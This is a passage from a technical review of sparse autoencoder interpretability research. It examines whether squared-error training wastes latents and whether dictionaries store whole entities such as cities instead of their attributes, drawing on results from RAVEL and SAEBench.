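| Success at changing the number of a sentence's subject with 5 latents | up from 0% to 7.1% in GPT-2, 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B |

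As the waste argument predicts, the second row shows that the SAE reconstructs everything else better once the dominant component no longer needs latents. Bypass gives the SAE one extra number per token, the exact component, but most of the gain remained when Delisle and Tan reduced the active latents to 63 to compensate. However, the gain is small outside Qwen-2.5-7B.

Another of their experiments suggests that the latents partly aligned with the dominant component aren't pure waste. When they started GPT-2's SAE with one latent already pointing along that component, the number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to 1, but the error outside the component rose from 14.9% to 16.5% of the variance. That error should have fallen if the other 64 had only been wasting capacity. Doubling the width of the dictionary left the count at 64, so the component doesn't keep absorbing new latents as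 Michaud and colleagues feared would happen with continuous features.

The last row of the table is closest to the tests compared here because it combines a cause test with an isolation test. An edit counted as a success only if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, and left the preference alone when a different noun changed. Delisle and Tan got similar results without retraining by excluding latents aligned with the dominant component from the ranking, with success rates of 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The original dictionaries therefore already contained latents that worked, but these had not been selected under the original ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, where the component is less dominant, the success rate was 64% to 65% under every method.

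Many published SAEs avoid the problem because their developers rescale activations or remove extreme ones before training. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside the component is typically only 2% to 5% larger than the total unexplained fraction. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be why these dictionaries miss a city's country.

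### A direction that the model mostly ignores

Braun and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variance just before layer 10 of GPT-2 small nearly coincides with that of the outlying activations at the first token. When they replaced the component along this direction at every later token with its value from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tried.

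The standard SAE still reconstructed the component accurately, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing partly away from this direction. The comparison SAE, trained on the model's output and on reconstruction at later layers, had 2 latents in the same cluster. This SAE reconstructed the component accurately at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly at later tokens (0.262), where the component's exact value hardly matters.

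This is the clearest case of squared error rewarding the reconstruction of something the model doesn't use, but it is limited. The 593 latents are about 1.3% of the 46,080 the dictionary started with, and some of them had interpretable meanings, so they may do more than reconstruct this one direction. The cluster comes from a two-dimensional map of the latents, which groups similar directions but doesn't show what each latent does.

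At layer 6, the same kind of map shows that both training methods produce finely divided latents, but in different regions. In one region, the standard SAE had 67 latents that promote words for starting a new idea, such as "Moreover" and "Finally", while the comparison SAE had 3. One of the 67 was specific to baking recipes. In another region, made up mainly of latents for the marker between documents, the comparison SAE had 48 latents and the standard SAE had 2. The map cannot show which of these divisions matter to the output.

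### The length of the activation vector

A dictionary could use latents to represent the length of the activation vector as well as single directions. An ordinary encoder scores a latent by the inner product of its weights $w_i$ with the activation vector $x$, which equals $\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert x \rVert \cos(x, w_i)$. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction therefore doubles every latent's score. However, most modern transformers divide the vector by its length before passing it to each part of a layer.

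Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, checked how little the length matters by exchanging properties between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging directions changed the output 219 times as much, in KL divergence, as exchanging lengths. They then trained SAEs with a different score:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x \rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

The encoder learns $a$ and $b$ (the formula omits the centring of $x$). When $a = 1$, the score is an inner product, up to a constant factor, and when $a = 0$, length has no effect. In training, $a$ settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one value. When each latent had its own value, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

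The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and about 80 active per token. The standard SAE and both versions of the new one each explained 77% of the variance. To test how well individual latents matched human concepts, Naihin and Stambler trained a classifier for each of eight tasks, using only the best latent for that task. Accuracy was 66.7% with the standard SAE, 80.8% with the shared exponent and 81.3% with separate exponents. The gains were largest for recognising languages and programming code, but the advantage was still 9.1 percentage points without those tasks. The standard SAE did better on sentiment, by 3.5 points.

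Many of the standard SAE's latents had no close match in the new SAE, and these fired 22 times as much on the longest quarter of activation vectors as on the shortest quarter. The corresponding ratio for the new SAE was 4.7. Naihin and Stambler conclude that some of the standard SAE's latents detect vector length when they could have represented concepts.

They also tested whether the loss was responsible by reweighting it to equalise the training signal across vector lengths, since long vectors contribute more squared error. This barely improved accuracy. A new encoder raised accuracy with the same squared-error loss, so the problem seems to be mainly how the encoder selects latents.

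The extra concept latents didn't help preserve the model's behaviour either. The scores for KL divergence and loss differed by no more than 0.001 across the three SAEs, although at 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 they had little room to improve. Classifier accuracy also doesn't measure whether swapping a latent would change the output.

Naihin and Stambler report that the standard SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of vectors were 9.5 times too long, giving an explained variance of −184 on that quarter. A value that low on a quarter of the tokens would pull the overall explained variance far below zero, so the −184 cannot come from the same calculation as the 77%.

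### A small component with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions by their effect on the output instead of their variance. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the model's final layer at that token and every later one. It averages the result over tokens and a thousand prompts:

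$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "Japan" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "Japan" now or later. Because the lens averages these effects, it can miss one that changes sign between contexts. The sensitivity matrix $F$ averages their squares, which cannot cancel.

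The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination of lens directions held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

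They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another. Swapping the lens parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. Swapping the two words' own lens directions did so in 88%.

This shows that a component with little variance can have a large effect, but it does not show that squared error ranks the two parts wrongly. Gurnee and colleagues scaled every change to the same size, so their experiment compares effects per unit of length. Unscaled, the lens part has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so its effect would be smaller. The remainder has about 14 times as much variance as the lens part, so squared error would rank them wrongly only if the output were more than 14 times as sensitive to the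 lens part. The ratio of sensitivities cannot be worked out from the success rates of 59% and 5%. The task also favours the lens, because the lens selects directions by their effect on which words the model says.

Much of the model's everyday behaviour also depends on variance outside the lens directions, which account for at most 10% of the variance in its activations. Removing the strongest lens directions reduced accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning to near zero, but left most predictions on ordinary text intact.

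Gurnee and colleagues report that only a small fraction of SAE latents point along lens directions, and that most of the others represent syntax and other low-level properties. This doesn't establish that SAEs miss the lens part. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that comparing single directions doesn't test the reconstruction, since several latents that each point elsewhere can add up to a vector along a lens direction. A direct test would split an SAE's error term into the same two parts and measure how much of the lens part the SAE misses. This could be done on open models, since the public code repository *JLence* reimplements the lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2.

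### What reconstructions leave out

Researchers have doubted since at least 2024 that reconstruction error is a good guide to behaviour. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) reviews experiments that compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length. The SAE errors raised the language model's loss more, and researchers described them as pathological. One possible explanation is that SAEs use capacity on variation that hardly affects behaviour, which should leave a disproportionate share of the important variation in their errors.

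Later experiments compared SAE errors with random errors whose direction was the difference between two real activations, and the SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful. The original baseline used random vectors that were equally likely to point in any direction, including many along which real activations hardly vary and to which the model may be insensitive. The original result therefore reflects the choice of baseline more than a bias in what SAEs omit.

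Engels and colleagues also studied the error that remains as dictionaries grow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, they fitted this formula for the unexplained fraction of variance in a dictionary of $W$ latents:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, going from 16,384 latents to about a million reduces the unexplained fraction from 31% to 22%. The formula also implies that no dictionary would get below 18.6%, but that figure is an extrapolation. Larger dictionaries also had high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

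The error that remains after an SAE's reconstruction does affect behaviour. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that a linear function of the original activation could predict and a part that it couldn't. Both parts raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. SAEs therefore leave out more than noise that the model ignores, but this doesn't show that they do so to make room for something less important. Some of the error may come from structure that a few active latents cannot represent, however wide the dictionary is.

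### Does lower squared error bring the output closer?

The strongest evidence against large-scale waste comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of different widths, replaced a language model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, and measured the effect on the model's output. With L0 fixed, squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in the model's loss. Under a power law, each halving of squared error divides the KL divergence by the same factor. If wider dictionaries used their extra latents only on variation that doesn't affect the model's output, squared error would fall while KL divergence stayed flat.

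Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean from each activation vector and scaled it to length one before training. This limits the influence of massive activations and vector length, so their result may not hold for SAEs trained on raw activations.

The relationship between squared error and the model's loss also depends on the training method. At the same squared error and L0, top-k SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship no longer held when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents after training. Squared error therefore predicts behaviour well among SAEs that differ only in width, but less well across designs.

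*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that at fixed sparsity, SAEs explained a larger share of the activation variance in larger language models, but their reconstructions preserved behaviour less well. The apparent reason is that the activations' variance grew with model size. This evidence is informal, and it comes from comparing SAEs across different language models, so it doesn't contradict a relationship found by widening the dictionary for one model.

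Lower squared error can also leave a lot of behaviour unexplained. When Gao and colleagues inserted a reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% when measured against setting the activations to zero, but that baseline damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

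### How much capacity is at stake

Trained dictionaries do waste some capacity this way, but the demonstrated amount is small. The latents that share the dominant component make up about 1% of a dictionary, and they crowd out other latents on few tokens. When Delisle and Tan filtered extreme activations in Qwen models, they removed about 0.8% of the total. Bypassing the component reduced the remaining error by less than 5% in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B. Waste this small is unlikely to determine whether a dictionary has a usable latent for a city's country.

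The evidence for poor measurement as an explanation is much stronger. The usual score can hide an error 890 times as large, and researchers found useful latents in an unchanged dictionary by ranking them better. Some reported SAE failures may therefore come from choosing the wrong latents.

Gao and colleagues' result makes large-scale waste less likely but cannot rule it out, because all of their SAEs minimise squared error. Each extra latent may help preserve the model's output, but less than a latent chosen for that purpose would. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs preserve the output with fewer active latents, which suggests that standard SAEs use some latents inefficiently.

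Preserving the model's output on ordinary text is also a weak test of whether a dictionary isolates the country a city is in, since a dictionary could pass it without having any latent that changes only the country.

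## Would a dictionary store the city instead of its country?

A dictionary could reconstruct the activation vector for Paris with a single latent that means "Paris". That latent would encode the country, the continent and the language together, so swapping it could not change the country alone. Whether training favours such latents depends partly on how many latents each way of representing a city needs.

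### Two codes for 3,552 cities

Suppose the vector at the last token of a city's name is the sum of four orthogonal parts: the country, the continent, the language, and a remainder for everything else about the city. An attribute code has a latent for each country, continent and language, so several latents are active on Paris. An entity code has one latent per city, which points along the sum of that city's four parts, so only the Paris latent is active on Paris.

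RAVEL covers 3,552 cities, which Huang and colleagues label with 158 countries, 6 continents and 159 languages.

| Code | Latents needed | Active on each city | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes only | 323 | 3 | The remainder |
| Attributes, plus a remainder latent for each city | 3,875 | 4 | Nothing |
| One latent per city | 3,552 | 1 | Nothing |

The first code is one-eleventh the size of the last, but it gives Paris and Lyon the same reconstruction. Adding a remainder latent for each city distinguishes them, but makes the attribute code larger than the entity code, and the attribute code still needs three more active latents.

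The remainder might consist of parts that cities share, such as being a port or a capital. Such parts need fewer latents in the dictionary but more active ones on each city. For example, RAVEL's other three attributes add 122 latitudes, 317 longitudes and 267 time zones, which brings the attribute code to 1,029 latents, with 6 active on each city. The total could be lower, because latitude and longitude are quantities. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an ideal dictionary needs at most two latents for data that vary along a single line. With two each for latitude and longitude, the total is 594, but 6 latents are still active on each city.

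### When width and L0 favour the city

Suppose each of the four parts has length 5, so the whole vector has squared length 100, and the dictionary already has the 323 attribute latents with room for one more. The squared error on a mention of Paris then depends on how many latents can be active for the city, besides those needed to represent the rest of the sentence.

| Active latents available for the city | Error with attribute latents | Error with a Paris latent |
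|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 |

If Paris appears on a share $p$ of tokens, giving it its own latent lowers the average squared error by $75p$, $50p$ or $25p$, depending on L0. The reduction is up to three times as large when L0 is low. When three places are available, the Paris latent also frees two of them for other content.

Giving a city its own latent lowers the loss most when the city is common, so a dictionary would probably have separate latents for Paris and London and represent small towns with attribute latents, such as one for their country. A wider dictionary would give rarer cities their own latents too.

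One latent for each RAVEL city would take up 22% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents, which is implausible if the dictionary also has to cover general text. It would take up only 2.7% of a dictionary with 131,072. The SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained have 16,384 latents, but their training data for each entity type came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity of that type. With more than four latents for every city in RAVEL, these SAEs have plenty of room for an entity code.

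### Which part of the loss prefers the city?

The sparsity rule favours storing the city. The attribute code represents Paris with four latents of size 5, and the entity code uses a single latent pointing along their sum. Both can reconstruct Paris exactly, so their squared error is the same. The L1 penalty depends on the sum of the activations, which is 20 for the attribute code and 10 for the entity code. With $\lambda = 2$ and the activations that minimise the loss, the standard loss on each mention of Paris is 36 for the attribute code and 19 for the entity code. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at equal reconstruction, both the L1 penalty and the top-k rule favour merging a pair of latents into one.

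When latents are scarce, storing the country can even reduce squared error more than storing the city. Starting from an empty dictionary, a France latent reduces the error by 25 on every mention of a French city, while a Paris latent reduces it by 100 but only on mentions of Paris. The France latent reduces total error more if French cities together appear more than four times as often as Paris.

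Squared error contributes to the entity code because it includes the remainder, the part of a city's representation that attribute latents don't capture, even if no prompt requires that information. If the remainder were tiny, attribute latents would reconstruct cities well, and a Paris latent would have little benefit beyond reducing the number of active latents.

Indirect evidence suggests that much of a city's activation vector encodes something other than its country. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that activation vectors are very similar in direction to the vectors the model produces for single tokens without context, and that the closest match is often nearly the same token as the one at that position. Much of the vector therefore depends on which token the model is reading. This doesn't directly measure how much is left besides the country, because a token's vector can also encode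 its country.

The standard loss also favours latents more specific than individual cities. Dorrell shows that giving every data point its own latent, the extreme case of feature splitting, minimises this loss when latents are unlimited. If two latents are active on some input, a third latent pointing along their sum can reconstruct that input equally well with a smaller penalty. "Paris" in a sentence about football and "Paris" in a sentence about fashion would then have different latents.

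### Absorption and splitting

Real dictionaries contain both general and specific latents, and the same pressure affects which of them activate on a given input. One result is absorption, as in the earlier example where a latent for India keeps one for Asia from activating.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) produced feature absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles to each other and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The experiment was then changed so that feature 1 appeared only when feature 0 was present. The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Reconstruction remained perfect, and the SAE used one active latent instead of two to represent both features together.

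Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One latent responds to most words that start with S, but not to "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much towards the "starts with S" direction as the general latent does, but it is about five times as active on that word, so it supplies a similar amount of the direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, deleting it had no significant effect.

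Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate rose with width and with sparsity. The measured rate is probably too low, because it counts only cases where one latent clearly takes over and the general one doesn't activate at all. The tests covered spelling, not geography, but the same reasoning applies wherever one property implies another. Paris implies France, and France implies Europe, so the latents for France and Europe could both fail to activate on Paris.

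Dorrell gives a more general reason to expect this. In an ideal dictionary trained with squared error and an L1 penalty, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless both point in the same direction. A Paris latent and a France latent that is always active on Paris would break this rule. Dorrell tested a related condition on a GPT-2 small SAE and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training, but did find some on French Wikipedia and on code. Every optimum must satisfy the rule, but the rule doesn't determine which optimum training will reach, and it doesn't account for the limits of a real encoder.

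Chanin and colleagues found an example of splitting in a Gemma dictionary, where one latent is for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another is for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". This need not harm an edit, since a mask can select both latents. The same would be true if "French city" split into coastal and inland cities. But if the splitting continues until each latent is for a single city, the result is an entity code, and selecting all the latents for French cities selects everything else about those cities along with their country.

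Attributes that don't imply each other can also merge into one latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent replacing separate latents for "red" and "triangle" when the two often occur together. A latent for French-speaking African cities would combine language and continent in the same way.

### Mixing correlated features

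Squared error more directly causes a failure called feature hedging, in which a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied a dictionary with a single latent and two orthogonal features, one of which appears only with the other.

We can call the features Europe and France. In one of their cases, Europe is present on 40% of inputs and France on a quarter of those, both at size 1. A latent that points along Europe misses France on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. The best direction contains about 0.3 parts of France for each part of Europe and reduces the average error to 0.07. The error rises from 0 to 0.08 on European inputs outside France but falls from 1 to 0.45 on French inputs.

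Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum. The latent must already be active on French inputs, so tilting its direction towards France doesn't make it active more often. A second latent would remove the need to compromise, though absorption could then occur instead.

The same researchers looked for mixing in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. Such movement suggests that the old latents had contained part of what the new ones represent. In Gemma-2-2B, the movement was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above chance at 65,536. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces mixing but worsens absorption.

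An SAE can also mix features when it has enough latents but too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 features at right angles, with an average of 11 present per input. The features were randomly correlated. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, the trained latents were mixtures of correlated features.

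They then compared that SAE with one they had built by hand from the correct 50 directions, also with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the hand-built one had 4.88. Training on squared error would therefore move an SAE away from the correct directions even if it started with them.

This is strong evidence that a lower reconstruction loss can mean worse latents, but only when the L0 is too low. At an L0 of 11, training with the same squared-error loss led to the correct features. Many public SAEs may be too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that an L0 below 100 is common, whereas their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B worked best as classifiers at around 200.

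Countries and continents are as strongly correlated as they can be, because France always occurs with Europe and never with Asia. In a smaller toy model, each latent included a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own feature and a negative component of features that tended not to. A France latent would likewise contain a positive component of Europe and a negative component of Asia. Replacing it with a Japan latent would change the continent as well as the country, which would lower the isolation score. Absorption would have a similar effect, because the France latent would then contain the whole Europe component.

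### What real dictionaries contain

No published study seems to have compared the number of entity latents with the number of attribute latents in the same dictionary. The closest, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), sorts 1,000 latents by whether a surface pattern or a concept best explains their strongest activations. It puts named entities in the same category as punctuation and markup, so we can't tell from the totals how many latents represent cities. It would be easy to count both kinds directly by running a public SAE on RAVEL's cities and recording whether each latent responds to one city, to one country's cities, or to some other group.

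Some dictionaries do have latents for individual entities. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, includes one from a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary with the automatic label "references to London and its related entities". The direction of such a latent can also contain the entity's attributes. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split an "Einstein" latent into parts including "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". Swapping the original latent changes all of these attributes together.

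There is more evidence about tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that 24% of latents do not respond to any single token shown alone, so about three quarters respond to at least one. Those latents aren't necessarily token-specific, because a latent for French cities would also respond to "Paris" alone. The paper also found that SAEs reconstruct frequent phrases more accurately and with fewer active latents, which would be expected if common phrases, but not rare ones, have their own latents.

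Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. They searched 3.9 million latents from six language models for ones that respond almost exclusively to one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small they found 364, 91% of them in the first layer. That is 0.12% of the latents in all twelve layers, but they report it as 1.48% because they divide by the width of one layer. Calculated their way, the share was 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B.

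These figures may understate the number of city latents because they exclude word fragments, and many city names end in one. When Cho and colleagues also accepted fragments, the GPT-2 count rose from 364 to 4,227. They left latents for multi-token names to future work.

They also tested whether the model needs single-token latents. They selected latents whose directions closely matched one token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that token. They then deleted each latent's contribution and measured the logit of its token. In 178 of 208 layers tested, the logit fell significantly more than when they deleted other latents of similar activation. For proper nouns, however, the average fall was only 0.07, and the logit changed by more than 0.1 for just 13% of the latents. In the Llama Scope dictionaries, the token's rank number at most doubled in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that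 other latents carried much of the same information.

So single-token latents affect the model, but often weakly. The test also measures only how deleting a "Paris" latent affects the word "Paris", while an edit of the country is meant to change the answer "France".

A dictionary full of city latents wouldn't prove that the training loss created the entity code, because the language model may already have one. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) matches single neurons in a model's early layers to places such as Athens, Boston and India, though it rates only some of the matches as trustworthy. One neuron matches both Japan and the Empire of Japan, so the matches aren't always unique. If the model computes with a direction for each city, an SAE that finds those directions describes the model correctly. The country may still have its own subspace elsewhere in the same vector, or in a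 later layer.

### Two predictions

Suppose Paris and Tokyo each have their own latent. Swapping both latents removes Paris and inserts Tokyo, so the answers about country and language should both change, much as they do when we swap the whole vector. The first prediction is therefore that any swap that includes entity latents will score high on cause and low on isolation.

Training the mask to preserve the other attributes wouldn't solve the problem. The mask can only include or exclude the two latents, and the disentanglement score is near 0.5 either way.

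A dictionary that gives some cities their own latents and represents others with attribute latents would produce less tidy results. If Paris has its own latent but a small Japanese town is represented by attribute latents, swapping only the country latents would add Japan without removing France, because the Paris latent would still encode France.

The second prediction is that a mask trained on some cities will fail on others. Suppose a latent responds only to Lima, and Lima is not among the training cities. The latent is inactive on both the base and the source in every training pair, so its mixing weight doesn't affect the output and gets no gradient from the cross-entropy loss. With a penalty on mask size, the weight moves towards 0. Swapping between Lima and another unseen city with its own latent then changes nothing, so the cause score is low and the isolation score is high. Without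 the penalty, the weight keeps its starting value, which determines the result.

RAVEL can distinguish this failure from a general failure to learn because it tests unseen cities separately from unseen prompts about familiar cities. If a dictionary stores the city instead of its country, its cause score should drop much more on unseen cities. Some drop is likely even without a dictionary. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on raw activations from layer 7 of Llama2-7B, and the classifiers predicted the country with 100% accuracy on new prompts but 78% on new cities. For language, the figures were 100% and 60%. A drop for SAE latents would therefore be evidence that they store the city only if it were larger than the drops for the neuron baseline and DAS.

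Their SAEs were trained on sentences chosen to mention entities from the training set, which also complicates the prediction. A city outside that set is unlikely to have its own latent, so information about it would have to be in latents for shared attributes, in latents for similar cities, or in the error term. A mask would carry over reliably to the new city only in the first case.

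## What do attribute-editing tests show?

RAVEL's results bear on both predictions about entity latents. The benchmark covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 100 |
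| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 60 |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 60 |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 50 |

Huang and colleagues split this material in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, with the same prompts throughout. The context split divides the prompts in the same proportions, with the same entities throughout. For their experiments on Llama2-7B, they kept the 2,800 entities and 260 templates on which the model was most accurate, with 94% to 97% of its answers correct.

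### The original results

The disentanglement scores below are percentages, averaged over attributes and then over entity types. The interventions took place at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
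| Neuron baseline | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron baseline, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial classifier looks for the subspace whose removal makes an attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict.

The SAE scored about 48%, better than principal components but worse than the neuron baseline, which uses no dictionary. The model answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so an intervention that does nothing can also score about 48%, which makes the SAE's lead over principal components less impressive.

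This SAE was weak by later standards. Huang and colleagues trained its 16,384 latents on Wikipedia text, with only about six sentences per latent, while Karvonen and colleagues later trained theirs on 500 million tokens. Huang and colleagues also chose latents with a linear classifier instead of a learned mask, and they left out the error term, so reconstruction damage lowers the SAE's score. The result is a historical starting point, and it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

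### Do the errors look like an entity code?

The SAE's country edits fit the first prediction of high cause and low isolation. On unseen cities, they scored 70% on cause and 40% on isolation. But two methods that don't use a dictionary showed the same pattern: the neuron baseline scored 71% and 45%, and DAS scored 84% and 30%. None of the three methods selected for isolation, and that alone may produce the pattern.

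For the other five city attributes, the SAE had the opposite problem. Its language edits did almost nothing, scoring 5% on cause and 92% on isolation. This is only weak evidence against entity latents, because Huang and colleagues reported whichever setting gave the highest average. They found that swapping more dimensions generally raises cause and lowers isolation. When a method can't separate attributes, a large swap and a tiny one can have nearly the same average, so small differences decide which one gets reported. With verbs, for example, the SAE scored 87% on cause and 15% on isolation for the past tense, but 4% and 93% for the definition, and both pairs average about 50%.

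The comparison between unseen entities and unseen prompts is more informative because it tests the second prediction, that edits would fail on unseen entities. The next table shows each score averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | Cause: unseen entities | Cause: unseen prompts | Isolation: unseen entities | Isolation: unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 29.2 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 61.6 |
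| Neuron baseline | 43.3 | 42.5 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Neuron baseline, multi-task | 46.8 | 47.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 51.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 48.2 | 87.8 | 83.0 |

On unseen entities, the SAE's cause score is only 3 points lower and its overall disentanglement score is slightly higher. The two DAS scores are about 16 points lower. These results don't fit a pure entity code, which should have produced a larger drop than DAS did.

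However, the SAE's cause scores were mostly too low to fall much. Its score for language, for example, was about 5% in both splits. Its score was high for only one city attribute, country, where it fell from 75% on unseen prompts to 70% on unseen cities. DAS's score for country fell by the same amount, from 89% to 84%.

The city results alone slightly support a partial entity code. Averaged over the six city attributes, the SAE's cause score was 6 points lower on unseen cities, while the score for DAS was 2 points lower and the scores for both neuron baselines were about 4 points higher. But the score for the adversarial classifier, which has no dictionary, was 8 points lower. Both the SAE method and the adversarial classifier rely on linear classifiers, which predict attributes much less accurately for new cities. The SAE's drop could therefore be due to how Huang and colleagues selected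 latents.

### The SAEBench version

SAEBench avoids several of these weaknesses. Karvonen and colleagues choose latents with a mask trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation. They test three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (birth country, field and gender). The language model is Gemma-2-2B, and the main set of SAEs was trained on its residual stream at layer 12.

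The tests leave out the error term because adding it back often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. That would happen if the error still carried some of Paris's old attributes. The small difference doesn't show that SAEs capture nearly all the information about the country, because leaving out the error removes what remains of France without adding the missing part of Japan.

A supervised comparison method, multi-task DAS trained together with a mask, scored 0.87. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents from the Gemma Scope collection. A method can score 0.5 without separating anything, so the SAE's score is a little over halfway between no separation and the supervised result. Some of the remaining gap may come from training time, because the supervised method trained for ten passes over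 the data and the SAE's mask for two.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

- **Design.** Matryoshka SAEs scored best on RAVEL at the L0 values that researchers normally use. The standard ReLU design scored worst.
- **L0.** Scores rose with the number of active latents, and the test favoured L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit forces several concepts into one latent.
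- **Width.** Most designs got worse on concept-separation tests as they got wider, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. This pattern is clearest on tests other than RAVEL.

A Matryoshka SAE applies squared error to nested parts of its dictionary. In Chanin's version, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the vector on their own, then the first 8,192, and then all 32,768. The smallest group has too few latents to give every city its own, so training should favor representing France before Paris. This design and a higher L0 both keep squared error, and their advantage is what one would expect if the problem lay in how sparsity divides information among latents.

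Chanin's RAVEL scores for Gemma Scope rose slightly with width, from 0.696 with 16,000 latents to 0.706 with 65,000. The difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs. This result is harder to reconcile with an entity code, because a wider dictionary would have more room for individual cities and should therefore score lower.

### Cities are harder than laureates

An average of 0.70 combines very different scores for the two entity types. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, ran the SAEBench test on a copy of Gemma-2-2B from which they had removed half the weights in its main matrices. The original Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.70 on this copy too, so the removal seems to have had little effect here.

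| Attribute | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: country | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| City: continent | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| City: language | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Laureate: birth country | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Laureate: field | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Laureate: gender | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

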